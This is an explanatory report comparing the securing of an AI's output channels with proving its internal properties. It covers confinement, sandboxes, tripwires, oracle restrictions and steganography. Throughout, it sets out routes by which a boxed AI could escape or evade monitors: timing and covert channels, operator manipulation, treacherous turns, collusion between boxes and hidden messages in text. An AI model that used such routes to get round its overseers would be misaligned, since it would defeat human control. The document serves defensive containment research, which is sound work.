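# Securing the output channels of advanced AI systems compared with guaranteeing their internal properties

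## What is an output channel, and what would it mean to guarantee one?

People who run an AI system they don't fully trust can put safeguards around it or inside it. External safeguards limit the ways the system's computation can affect anything else, while internal safeguards are established properties of the algorithm that hold wherever it runs. Computer scientists have worked on external safeguards since the early 1970s, long before there were AI systems worth confining, and most of the vocabulary comes from computer security.

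A toy system can illustrate the definitions. Kumar (2019), in *Verification / Security / Containment*, described an AI whose only job is factoring. It receives a number n that is the product of two primes and must return those primes, so for 91 it should print 7 and 13. Such a system is an oracle AI, which *Risks and mitigation strategies* describes as one that "does not act, but only answers questions". Factoring is a useful example because anyone can check an answer by multiplying, however much computing it took to find.

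An *output channel* is any route by which what the system computes changes something outside it. The printed line "7 13" is an *intended channel*, one that the designers built and know about. The delay before the line appears and the electric power the machine draws are also channels, if the program can vary them and somebody can notice. These are *unintended channels*, because nobody designed them for communication. (Security engineers call such a channel a side channel when a program gives something away through it by accident, and a covert channel when it does so on purpose.) *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* similarly distinguishes the channels that researchers open to study an advanced AI system from those that the system may open itself if the setup is poor, by hacking or by using its circuits as a radio transmitter.

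A *box*, or containment, is the hardware, software and rules that confine a system to a limited set of intended channels. The most common kind is a *sandbox*, an isolated software environment for running untrusted code. Kumar's box for the factoring system had to block all influence on the world "except for well-formatted answers to the task question".

The definition of an output channel includes routes that go through people. If a person reads "7 13" and acts on it, that action is also an effect of the system.

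### The attacker inside

Most computer security protects a machine from people outside it, whereas boxing treats the program running on the machine as the attacker. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a research agenda from the Future of Life Institute, says this change of perspective would probably raise new security questions, and it lists software, psychological and hardware containment as separate tasks. These aim, respectively, to stop a program from exploiting a bug in the sandbox, talking its operator into helping it, or making the machine emit a signal.

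The designers treat the program as an attacker so that their safeguards do not depend on its good behaviour, and they can do this without believing that it is hostile.

What an attacker can do depends heavily on where it is. *Side-channels*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes several cases. An outsider can tamper with a computation by opening the computer and putting electrodes on the memory bus, or spy on it with a precise clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor. An attacker that exists only as a mathematical function inside the machine can shape the function's answer, and perhaps how hard the answer is to compute. If the answer then reaches people, the consequences may spread in ways that are hard to avoid or even notice.

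If a machine correctly computes a deterministic function (one that always gives the same result for the same inputs), the result can depend only on those inputs. So a sandbox without clocks, network access or sources of randomness should, according to *Side-channels*, prevent the program from learning anything about the outside that its inputs do not reveal. Commenters objected that no real machine computes perfectly, and that a single exploitable fault might be enough. The post's author agreed that real machines are imperfect but thought the resulting leak negligible. This argument covers only information coming into the box, which also has to deal with effects going out.

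### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave the outward problem its name in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). He imagined a customer who runs a program, the "service", that somebody else owns. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but bad work at least leaves wrong outputs as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no evidence.

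Lampson's definition of confinement requires that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data". This is difficult to achieve because the safeguard has to hold even for programs that nobody has inspected, including ones written to defeat it.

Suppose that the service is the factoring program, and that the customer wants to keep the two primes secret, as the user of an encryption key would. Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can remember the primes and hand them over when its owner next calls it, write them to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. Others are less so:

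- If the program charges for its work, it can encode digits of the primes in the bill.
- Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. Whether a file is open can therefore stand for a 1 or a 0, which a second program reads by trying to open the same file. With two more files as clocks, the service can send a steady stream of bits while doing nothing but opening and closing files that it has permission to read.
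- The program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk traffic. Another program on the same machine notices the change in speed. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get the message through however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

Lampson sorted the channels into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, single out the timing channel, which conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens.

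A program cannot leak data if it keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. Lampson thought such total isolation quite impractical, because even ordinary running involves the supervisor, the part of the operating system that allocates the machine's resources. He proposed trusting the supervisor and having it control everything that could serve as a signal. The customer fixes the bill and the pace of work in advance, and the supervisor enforces them, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses. If that is too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on how fast data leaks.

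All of this depends on having a complete list of channels. Lampson held that a supervisor's designer must list every possible channel and then block each one. He thought their number "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of his argument, he assumed that his own examples were complete.

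An oracle AI makes the problem harder in one respect. Lampson's receiver is an accomplice who knows the code and is waiting for the message, but an AI's answer can affect what its reader does even if the reader isn't colluding with anyone.

### The two guarantees

Lampson also observed that confinement is not an intrinsic property of a program. It is a constraint that somebody imposes on the program when it runs. That observation separates the two kinds of claim that a safety engineer might try to establish:

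- *Channel guarantee*: for every behaviour of whatever is in the box, and for every route out of the box, the effects outside stay within an allowed set.
- *Internal guarantee*: for every input that this particular algorithm can receive, the algorithm has property P.

A small checking program between the AI and the screen can provide a channel guarantee for the printed line. The program passes a line only if the line consists of two primes, the smaller one first, whose product is n; otherwise it prints "no answer". Since every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, the screen can show only "7 13" or "no answer" when n is 91. Proving this doesn't require examining the AI, so the guarantee holds whether the AI is a lookup table, a neural network or a superintelligence that means harm.

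However, this claim holds for only one route. The AI may still have others, such as its choice of when to submit its line and how hard to work the processor in the meantime. To extend the claim to every route, an engineer needs either a complete list of the routes or an argument that none exists outside the list. A channel guarantee therefore has to cover everything the AI might do and every way those actions might affect the outside world.

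As an example of an internal guarantee, suppose the algorithm in the box is trial division, which divides n by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number goes in exactly. The first number to do so must be prime, because any smaller factor of it would have divided n earlier. So for every n of the right form, the algorithm returns the correct primes. This proof follows the algorithm's steps and covers its possible inputs. It doesn't need a list of routes, and it holds on any machine that runs the algorithm faithfully, but it doesn't apply to other algorithms.

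A guarantee also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A factoring program that uses trial division can be proved correct, but it takes longer when the smaller prime is larger, so its running time reveals something about the answer. Correctness is easy to state. The properties of interest in an advanced oracle are harder to state, such as taking no account of how its answers will affect its readers. Many of the routes on Lampson's list would matter much less if an algorithm provably never tried to signal.

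### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave computer security an exact definition of noninterference, meaning that one party has no influence on another. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

To make this precise, they modelled a computer system as an abstract machine that receives commands from users, changes state, and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands from any mixture of users. Let see(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has processed w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G struck out. In this notation, group G does not interfere with group G′ if

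see(w, u) = see(purge(w), u), for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

If G contains the AI and G′ contains everyone outside the box, the formula requires that the people outside see exactly what they would have seen if the AI had done nothing. Like Lampson's "any program", the phrase "for every sequence w" means that this must hold whatever the AI does.

The formula compares a run that happened with one that did not, so an auditor cannot find a violation by searching a log for forbidden acts. According to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, security properties of this sort "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". For example, an answer that arrives after three seconds leaks information if it would have arrived after two had the AI done something different, even though nothing is wrong with a three-second delay in itself.

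Nobody can test infinitely many sequences one at a time, but the formula can be proved from facts about single steps. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) sets out the method, which builds on a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer. The machine's states are grouped into classes, so that states in the same class look identical to user u. The proof then requires three conditions. Two states in the same class must give u the same outputs. The same action, taken in both states, must lead to states that still look identical to u. An action by anyone who must not influence u must never move the machine out of its current class. If these conditions hold, the formula follows for sequences of any length by induction.

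For the factoring system, full noninterference is too strong a requirement, since it would block the answer as well. The designers want the AI to influence the reader only through the checking program. Rushby discusses the same pattern in an encryption device, where plaintext may reach the network only through approved components. He reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original method for such cases was incorrect and that Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory treatment. To decide whether an action by the AI may influence the reader, one has to check everything that happened after it to see whether the checker acted in between.

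Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function contains all the information the system gives its users. They note that users can presumably learn things in other ways, outside the system, but they do not try to describe those. Their formula therefore covers every sequence of commands, but only the routes for information that are included in the model.

### Tests, proofs and what a proof rests on

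Suppose the factoring system handles a million test numbers correctly and promptly. This is good evidence that it will handle similar numbers, but it is not a guarantee. The difference matters more than usual with an attacker inside the box, because a program can behave well on every number except one that the testers are very unlikely to try. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) grades safety claims by how much they cover. A claim is empirical if it rests on finitely many tests, distributional if it concerns inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and universal if it holds for every value the AI could emit.

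The usual way to reach a universal claim about software is *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its *specification*, a precise written statement of what it must do or must never do. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a verification theorem about an AI agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can therefore still go wrong because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot empties its container on the floor so that it can clean up the same dirt again.

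No proof can settle whether ψ was the right requirement, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check ψ against. Goguen and Meseguer had a similar view of security. They described four stages: finding out what a community of users needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the statement. They wrote that only the proof is purely mathematical.

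Kumar's factoring box shows how much a guarantee can depend on the wording of its specification. The specification requires the printed answer to be a well-formed pair of numbers, but does not require the pair to multiply to n. Because of how the box rewards the AI, it checks the product only on runs where it withholds the answer. A program inside could therefore print any two numbers without violating the specification, and the proof would still be sound. The stricter checker described earlier, by contrast, leaves a choice between two messages.

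A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to apply to the real system. Kumar proved his theorem about the box's machine code, the instructions the processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. He still had to trust that the computer loads the code correctly and that his logical model of the processor is accurate. The trusted base also includes the specification.

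The trusted base for a channel guarantee includes the assumption that every externally visible effect available to the AI passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this *effect exclusivity*. A proof about the checking program constrains the AI's effects on the outside world only if this assumption holds. Moon and Varshney assume it, and they leave faults in the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware to other safeguards. An internal guarantee also rests on assumptions, including that the machine runs the algorithm as written and that P captures what its authors cared about.

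This report examines the claim that an AI's output channels are harder to guarantee than its internal properties, because a computer affects its surroundings through people, networks and physics by more routes than anyone can list. Moon and Varshney defend the rival claim that the container can be formally verified because it is conventional software, while nobody can formally verify the learned behaviour of the AI inside it.

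## How do boxing proposals restrict the channels?

Before anyone can verify a container, its designers have to decide which channels it should block. Proposals for boxing advanced AI systems have made this choice differently since 2010, and almost every restriction they propose makes the AI less useful.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the extreme case, a "leakproof" design that puts the AI in a simulated world whose laws let nothing out. Its makers watch how it behaves there before deciding whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers argued that a truly leakproof simulation would be impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them. The makers must at least observe the AI, and what they see may change what they do.

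The observers also control the exits, so a system that understood them well enough could persuade them to open one through its behavior, even without a text channel. Chalmers therefore wanted to limit the information going into the simulation as well. The makers would not talk to the AI or give it human texts, and they would leave few quirks that could reveal that its world was designed. He still expected that a superintelligence with a reason to leave would find a way out. He recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, for which they are at least safer than robots.

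### A container for tests

Later proposals draw on computer security and have a more modest aim. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability at most mental tasks.

One proposal's example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers to maximise its score. Human players have already found bugs in a Mario game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the score field. If the software that reports the score to the AI can hold larger numbers, the AI could score higher still by breaking out of the game and into the computer running it. This would not require hostility to people, but it does mean that a test for such behaviour can itself be dangerous.

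A container for these tests has to meet six requirements:

- It blocks unintended channels in both directions, including radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk, and anything stored from one test to the next.
- It keeps log files and debugging information out of the AI's control, so that researchers see the computation that actually took place.
- It supports automatic checks that can shut the AI down, and that the AI can neither remove nor study in detail.
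- It makes every run repeatable, with all randomness coming from a known starting number.
- It returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It stops experiments on shared hardware from signalling to each other.

Several of the six requirements protect the accuracy of an intended channel rather than closing an unintended one. For example, people read and act on a log even if the AI can edit it. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six, but they thought engineers could build it from existing tools and a few new components.

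### Sandboxes and virtual machines

The 2016 paper compares three kinds of sandbox:

| Restriction | What it blocks | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe programming language | Actions that the program's code does not contain, such as opening a network connection | Popular machine-learning libraries rely on unsafe languages, so developers must replace or harden them | Unsafe libraries that the program still calls; computations that make the memory chips themselves misbehave |
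| Operating-system sandbox | Files and system functions that the program has not declared in advance | Little, beyond setting it up | Bugs in the sandbox |
| Virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) | Direct control of the hardware, including the built-in software that survives a restart | Little on ordinary processors, but it works poorly with graphics processors | Bugs that let a program reach the real computer; graphics processors that share its memory |

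A stricter option is to emulate the processor in software, one instruction at a time. Malware analysts do this, but it slows programs so much that it would heavily burden AI research.

Modern AI systems run on graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and need the low-level hardware access that a sandbox tries to deny. Large AI systems also run on many computers at once, so the container has to let those machines communicate with each other while isolating them from everything else. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports that existing sandboxes were not designed for this.

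They also searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandbox and virtual machine they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that humans are able to find, but saw no reason to think the result would hold against something smarter.

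The box also includes the programs that people use to look at the AI's output. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* asks whether an AI could censor its own logs by adding invisible control characters that change what appears on the screen. It also asks whether it is safe to copy and paste the AI's text, open its files, or attach a debugger, which the program being debugged might attack.

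### Removing the network

Cutting the network connection closes an AI's most direct route to the outside, which it could use to copy itself or operate other machines. A firewall cuts the connection in software, while an air gap leaves the computer physically unconnected.

How much a restriction reduces an AI's usefulness depends on the task. A research assistant needs internet access, but a system that factors numbers does not. Internet access is also hard to make read-only, as Turchin (2021) pointed out in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, because using the internet means constantly sending commands to it. Even a request for a web page contains an address that the AI chose. Turchin's compromise is to store an old copy of the internet inside the box, which the AI can read without sending requests out, although the copy lacks recent information.

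An air gap leaves other problems. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to make unofficial connections when the gap got in the way of their work. Data can also cross the gap on a flash drive. Disconnecting a computer also does not stop the AI from falsifying its test results, disabling its monitors or hiding copies of itself in the hardware. Hidden copies matter when the hardware leaves the building, and the survey lists the safe disposal of a box after shutdown as a separate research problem.

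Shielding is meant to close the physical routes that remain, such as radio emission. The technology exists, but in 2016 its main users were the armed forces. The survey separates two tasks. Engineers can first look for signals that known technology could send, for example through vibrations or small changes in power use. They would then have to consider technology that the AI might invent, but they have no list of it to work through, because only the laws of physics limit what it could be.

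Another option is to put the computer far from Earth. Turchin suggests the Moon, or Mars, where the signal delay would also prevent quick access to websites. On Pluto, the AI would have almost no ability to communicate, so people would also have difficulty getting answers from it.

### Restricting what goes in

An AI can plan an escape more easily if it knows what surrounds it. Babcock and colleagues would therefore withhold from it personal information about the researchers, manuals for the hardware and software, and books on psychology, salesmanship or computer security. Hiding information is more practical here than in ordinary security, because the researchers control everything the AI learns from.

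How well this works depends on how much an AI can infer from very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has speculated that a superintelligence could infer much about the world from a tiny amount. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, has argued that knowledge requires a lot of gradual observation. If Yudkowsky is right, removing a few books would not help much.

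Withholding information about people seriously hinders any system that is supposed to learn human values. The system needs to know what people want and how they behave, but the same information is useful for manipulating them. The guidelines leave open whether some subset of this information would be enough for learning values but not for manipulation.

### Restricting answers and their readers

The restrictions above apply to channels the AI is not supposed to use, but oracle designs also narrow the one it is supposed to use. Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined several ways of controlling an oracle. They covered physical boxing, the risk that the oracle manipulates its users, and which questions are safe to ask. They also covered an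 internal safeguard, utility indifference, which means giving the oracle goals under which it has nothing to gain from certain outcomes. They found that even this narrow kind of AI presents considerable challenges.

In the same year, Yampolskiy treated this as a case of Lampson's confinement problem. According to the 2017 guidelines, his proposal classifies levels of communication by how much information the AI and its users share, and includes a protocol for removing hidden messages from the AI's answers. Hiding a message in the free choices of an innocent-looking output is called steganography. An AI can do this through word choice when it writes an essay, but it has almost no free choices when it can only answer yes or no. The strictest version of the proposal allows only a small number of yes/no questions and shuffles the answers securely before anyone sees them.

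Babcock and colleagues would restrict the format of an AI's output more tightly as the AI becomes more capable. People should stop holding two-way conversations with it beyond some level of intelligence, and should be careful even with log files and performance figures beyond a higher level. Pictures also need care because they can hide a message for a person or an attack on the program that displays them.

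These limits can be very effective against persuasion, but they remove most of the reasons for building the AI. They also make the system harder to study, because researchers learn little from one that only answers yes or no. The limits restrict the form of an answer but don't control what people do after reading it.

The other way to protect the reader is to choose who reads. In an AI laboratory only a few people need direct contact with the system, so the laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Those few are then the targets of whatever manipulation the AI is capable of. The survey and Turchin propose further precautions:

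- No single person has the authority to release the AI.
- Software records what the operators do, in a place they cannot reach.
- Supervisors stage false alarms to see how operators decide under pressure.
- Delays between an answer and any action give people time to reconsider.
- Operators may not carry data storage in or out.

These precautions mostly guard against an operator who lets the AI out of the box. The survey notes that a manipulated operator could help the AI without disabling any safeguard, because information taken from an answer could contribute to a larger plan outside. An outsider could also receive a message without understanding it, and an employee might release the AI on purpose for ideological reasons.

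The more valuable a boxed AI's answers are, the more is lost by restricting who can read them. A drug it designs is useful only if chemists make it and patients take it, and by then the output has reached many people whom nobody screened.

### Tripwires

A tripwire shuts the AI down when a monitor detects a warning sign. This limits how long the AI can use a channel, but it doesn't close the channel in advance.

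Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires from semantic ones. A technical tripwire monitors how the program runs, for example whether it uses an unexpected amount of memory or has changed its own code. This kind of tripwire can work even if its designer doesn't understand the algorithm. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers, so its designer has to know how the AI represents plans.

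Turchin's proposal depends on detecting such a plan early, at what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", when a previously cooperative AI turns against its operators. An AI cannot conceal its thoughts until it has thought of doing so, so an outside monitor should briefly be able to see that first thought of concealment. Turchin would also plant decoys, such as fake source code or an apparent way to get more memory, and stop any AI that tried to use them.

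That brief interval is useful only if somebody can read the system's thoughts. Turchin acknowledges that the internal processes of most neural networks are opaque, and that a system might act effectively against human interests without a readable plan. This external safeguard therefore requires knowledge of the algorithm, and its effectiveness is limited by the methods for inspecting the system.

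Tripwires also have practical drawbacks. Monitoring can slow the system down, and developers may switch off an alarm after repeated false alarms. An AI that could read the monitoring code might find ways around it. The alarm is also an output channel, so the guidelines suggest that a detection system might have to censor its report of what happened, in case the AI had arranged the details for somebody to read.

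### Resets and a limited number of runs

If operators erase the AI's memory after each task, it cannot use that memory to pass information to later runs or learn about its operators over time. In Lampson's terms, this removes a storage channel. It also prevents the AI from learning on the job or carrying out a long project. The reset has to cover the hardware as well, since a program that can rewrite a machine's built-in software can leave information there for the next run. Even then, information can pass between runs through the operators, as when an answer on Monday influences the question they ask on Tuesday.

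Turchin would also limit the number of times anyone uses a powerful AI. Suppose that each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is then

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. So a laboratory that needed only a few answers could tolerate safeguards that would be much too weak for a system in constant use.

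The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows the risk per use. That risk is also unlikely to stay constant, since an AI waiting for a good opportunity would behave well until one came. Turchin suggests using the AI fewer times by asking it to write a simpler program that does the remaining work, such as searching for drugs. This reduces the number of questions, but one of the answers is then a program, which can carry far more information than a yes or no and which somebody has to check.

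### Isolation against usefulness

The 2016 paper and the 2017 guidelines sort these restrictions by how much they burden the developer. *Light* containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, and includes sandboxes and firewalls. *Medium* containment noticeably slows the work, for example by requiring special hardware or constant outside supervision. *Heavy* containment severely limits what the AI can do or how people can develop it. Examples include restricting the AI to yes/no answers and running it in encrypted form so that it computes on data it cannot read.

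Earlier researchers concentrated on heavy containment because they assumed a superintelligence that could exploit any theoretically possible weakness. Babcock and colleagues thought that developers in a competitive field would not adopt it, since they would fall behind. They expected responsible developers to accept measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude, which leaves the strongest containment to laboratories under the least competitive pressure.

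The guidelines also warn that if a box is too inconvenient, a researcher may break something essential to security to get around a limitation. The survey therefore counts "uptake", whether AI builders want to use a container, as a desirable attribute, along with security and ease of inspection.

Turchin estimates that a complete boxing system would cost billions of dollars and take years of work by hundreds or even thousands of people, and that it could be obsolete as soon as new kinds of AI appeared. He also thinks that a very effectively isolated AI would be useful only for abstract mathematics. A laboratory that trusts its box might also run more dangerous experiments than it otherwise would.

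### Combining restrictions

Since any one restriction may fail, most proposals use several. Babcock and colleagues recommend layers of different kinds, so that an attacker who gets through one may set off an alarm and still faces another. The layers protect less if the AI can skip some of them. For example, an AI that persuades an operator to release it doesn't need to defeat the virtual machine.

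Turchin models his four layers on those of a nuclear power plant. The first is a safe design, the second watches for the treacherous turn and prevents uncontrolled self-improvement, the third is the box, and the fourth consists of emergency measures against an AI that has already escaped. He puts most of his hope in the first two and writes that if the box is needed, "we most likely already failed". He gives it about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

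Turchin's estimate for the whole system is more favourable. He counts about 30 measures and supposes that each has a 90 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. That assumption is doubtful because the same AI faces every measure. An AI clever enough to hide its plans from one monitor can probably hide them from another, and many of the measures have no effect on an AI that gets out through its operator. Turchin wants to use the system to keep a roughly human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence, and does not expect it to contain one.

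*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) instead starts with several superintelligences of very different designs, each in a separate box. No human reads anything they write. Their one intended channel is an interface where they post material for each other, including proofs that they are aligned (can be trusted to act as people would want), requests to modify themselves, and reports of hidden messages in other systems' posts. They vote on all of these but cannot see each other's votes. A system with a good voting record leaves its box once several others with good records have accepted its proof of alignment.

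With no human judge, the protocol has to find the honest voters by looking for a group whose members keep agreeing. If two honest systems make mistakes independently with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂.

With error rates of 5 per cent, this gives 90.5 per cent agreement. Negozio assumes that any pair containing a dishonest system agrees only half the time. With n systems and m votes, the probability that at least one pair's agreement rate differs from its expected value by γ or more is at most n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²). For ten systems, 500 votes and γ = 0.1, that is about 0.4 per cent. A threshold of 70 per cent agreement would then almost certainly pick out exactly the honest systems.

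The result depends on the assumption about dishonest pairs. Negozio defends it by arguing that there are endless possible lies but only one truth, so systems that cannot communicate will not converge on the same lie. This argument doesn't cover a system that votes honestly until it gets out, which would agree with the honest group almost all the time, or two systems that independently vote for whatever weakens the boxes. Negozio also treats an undetected hidden message as one that nobody received, although a cooperative receiver could read it and keep quiet. The protocol offers large rewards for reporting such messages, but a reward works only on a system that values it more than what it could gain by colluding.

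The protocol also assumes that secure boxes are available. Negozio gives no design for physical isolation and acknowledges that running many boxes raises the chance that at least one leaks.

### A testing tool or the main strategy

Babcock and colleagues want to use containment to develop AI systems with better internal properties, and describe it as "not a long-term solution for AI safety". One of these properties is value learning, in which the AI learns what people value and promotes it. Another is corrigibility, meaning the AI helps its makers find and correct its faults, or at least doesn't resist. A system with both properties would not need a box, but developers are unlikely to get them right on the first attempt, and the box limits the damage while they try.

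The survey also argues that watching an AI in a box is not enough. Its owners will eventually want to use it, and a deceptive AI has every reason to behave well until they do, so good behaviour inside the box is weak evidence of how it would behave outside. Researchers need to read the system's beliefs and goals directly to tell whether its good behaviour is genuine, which is why the survey calls transparency important, "perhaps even more so than containment per se".

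Some advocates of strict containment would make it the main strategy instead. They argue that an AI can do harm only by influencing the world, and that isolating a machine is a clear engineering goal, while alignment may take decades. They add that even an imperfect box gives people more time, whereas a powerful AI with almost the right goals could be catastrophic once it is free. To protect the operators, they propose training, short shifts, dry and unpersuasive answers, and staff who cannot open the box. They think a confined oracle would still be enormously useful, and that governments would have to require containment because companies have commercial reasons to avoid it.

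The advocates' point about partial success is a good one for systems of moderate ability, and both Chalmers and Turchin accept boxing at that stage. It is weaker for a superintelligence, which may need only one opening to escape. The extra time a box provides also helps only if people use it well. And a box constrains only the AI inside it. Turchin warns that careful laboratories would hold back their own systems while less careful ones went ahead, so the regulation the advocates want would have to reach every developer capable of building such an AI.

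## How much can a permitted answer still do?

If the box works perfectly, the AI can affect the outside only through the intended channel. Its influence then depends on how many different answers the box allows and on what people do with the one they receive.

### Counting the free choices

If a box accepts any of N distinguishable outputs, an AI that chooses among them can send log₂ N bits of information. This is the *capacity* of the channel for one answer. One acceptable output gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, and 1,024 give 10 bits. Any difference a reader can notice counts, including the order of the words and when they appear.

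For the factoring system with n = 91, the count depends on the details of the checking program:

- If it passes only "7 13", with the smaller prime first, the AI has no choice and the capacity is 0 bits.
- If it passes the primes in either order, the AI can choose between "7 13" and "13 7", which is 1 bit.
- If it insists on sorted primes but the AI may also decline to answer, there are again two possible outputs, so the option to refuse adds 1 bit. (Either order plus refusal makes three outputs, or about 1.6 bits.)
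- If the answer can appear at any time within a minute, and a reader can time it to the millisecond, the AI has 60,000 moments to choose from. That adds about 16 bits.

The timing of an answer can carry far more information than the answer itself. The remedy is to hold every result, including a refusal, until a fixed time.

Kumar's box for the same task reads the AI's text as two numbers and prints those numbers itself, so the AI cannot signal with extra spaces or leading zeros. But the box doesn't check the product of the numbers, so an AI that may use up to 100 digits for each can choose among 10²⁰⁰ pairs. That choice can carry about 664 bits, or roughly 80 characters of ordinary text. Even when the box withholds the answer, it prints an error message if the AI did not submit a well-formed pair, so a reader still learns 1 bit.

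Capacity also adds up over time. An AI that answers a thousand yes/no questions can send up to 1,000 bits to anyone who keeps the answers.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Prose leaves many more choices open. A 500-word answer with 50 places where either of two words would do, such as "big" or "large", has 2⁵⁰ versions that all mean the same thing. By choosing among them, the AI can hide 50 bits, enough to spell about ten letters, and a reader who doesn't know the code will see nothing odd.

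There are less clumsy ways to hide a message in a permitted answer than choosing between synonyms. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a list of probabilities, and a hidden message can determine the draws. The method in *Discop* (2023) makes several copies of the list, all with the same probabilities, and encodes the message in the choice of copy. The text has exactly the same statistics as the model's ordinary output, so no statistical test can do better than guessing. *Perfectly secure steganography using minimum entropy coupling* reached a similar result by another method. The measured difference between text with and without a message was about as small as the computer's numerical precision.

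These methods can also hide a lot of information. According to *Discop*, an earlier scheme with slightly weaker secrecy hid about 3 to 5 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer could hide 1,500 to 2,400 bits.

A monitor that sees only the text can't be relied on to catch messages hidden in an AI's answers. However, somebody must be able to decode these messages, which normally means sharing a secret key with the sender. An unsuspecting reader can't do this, but an accomplice could, and so might another copy of the same AI that later reads the answers.

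The sender must also control the random draws. The box can remove that control by drawing the tokens itself, using random numbers the AI can neither choose nor predict. The AI would then have to send its message by distorting the probabilities. A box that can inspect the probabilities can measure this distortion if it knows what the undistorted ones should be.

### Removing the choice

The most direct way to reduce capacity is to ask questions that have only one acceptable answer. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, suggested giving a confined AI a problem "with a unique and verifiably correct answer" and releasing its answer only if it passes the check. He noted that if the problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing among them. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* makes the same point about an oracle that may output only provably correct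 answers to formal questions. If the question fully determines the answer, the oracle can only give that answer or none.

davidad, the online name of David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has described what to do as this becomes harder. If the solution is provably unique, there is no room for a hidden message. If solutions differ only in some irrelevant way, such as the order of a list, the box can convert each one to a standard form, as it does when it sorts the primes. Where no standard form is available, the box can keep the solution inside and let users only query it, for example by asking for the next action. The users would have to prove that each query gets the same reply from every equivalent solution.

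Most practical problems have many solutions that really differ. For these, davidad would cap the number of different behaviours that satisfy the specification, which would also limit the channel's capacity. He suggested that 2 bits a day might be acceptable. At that rate, the 50-bit message above would take 25 days.

Often there will be too many acceptable solutions for such a limit. In that case he would allow the variety but restrict how far the AI can bias the choice. The measure he proposes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities P with which the box actually produces each solution x with a neutral reference Q:

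D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

Suppose 1,024 bridge designs meet the specification, and a neutral box would pick each with equal probability. An AI that always gets its favourite design scores 10 bits. An AI that can only narrow the choice to half of the designs, each still equally likely, scores 1 bit. If the AI biases the choice differently for each message it might send, the receiver learns, on average, no more than the average score across those messages.

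The bound applies only if the randomness is beyond the AI's control, so davidad specifies a stream of certified randomness. His reference Q is a kind of average over all correct behaviours. Nobody can list them all for a hard engineering problem, so he hopes to derive a bound or a statistical estimate instead. He says he has not worked out all the details.

*A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023) also proposes a simpler restriction, which is to limit the complexity of any plan that leaves the box and give complicated plans a lower score, so that no plan has room for a message large enough to contain another superintelligence. Davidad worries that a malicious system could design something such as a machine, prove that the design meets the safety specification, and encode a harmful message in details that the specification ignores. He expected penalties on complexity and on biased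 choice to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted to fund an experiment on it by the end of 2025. He gave the whole research programme about a 30 per cent chance of working in time.

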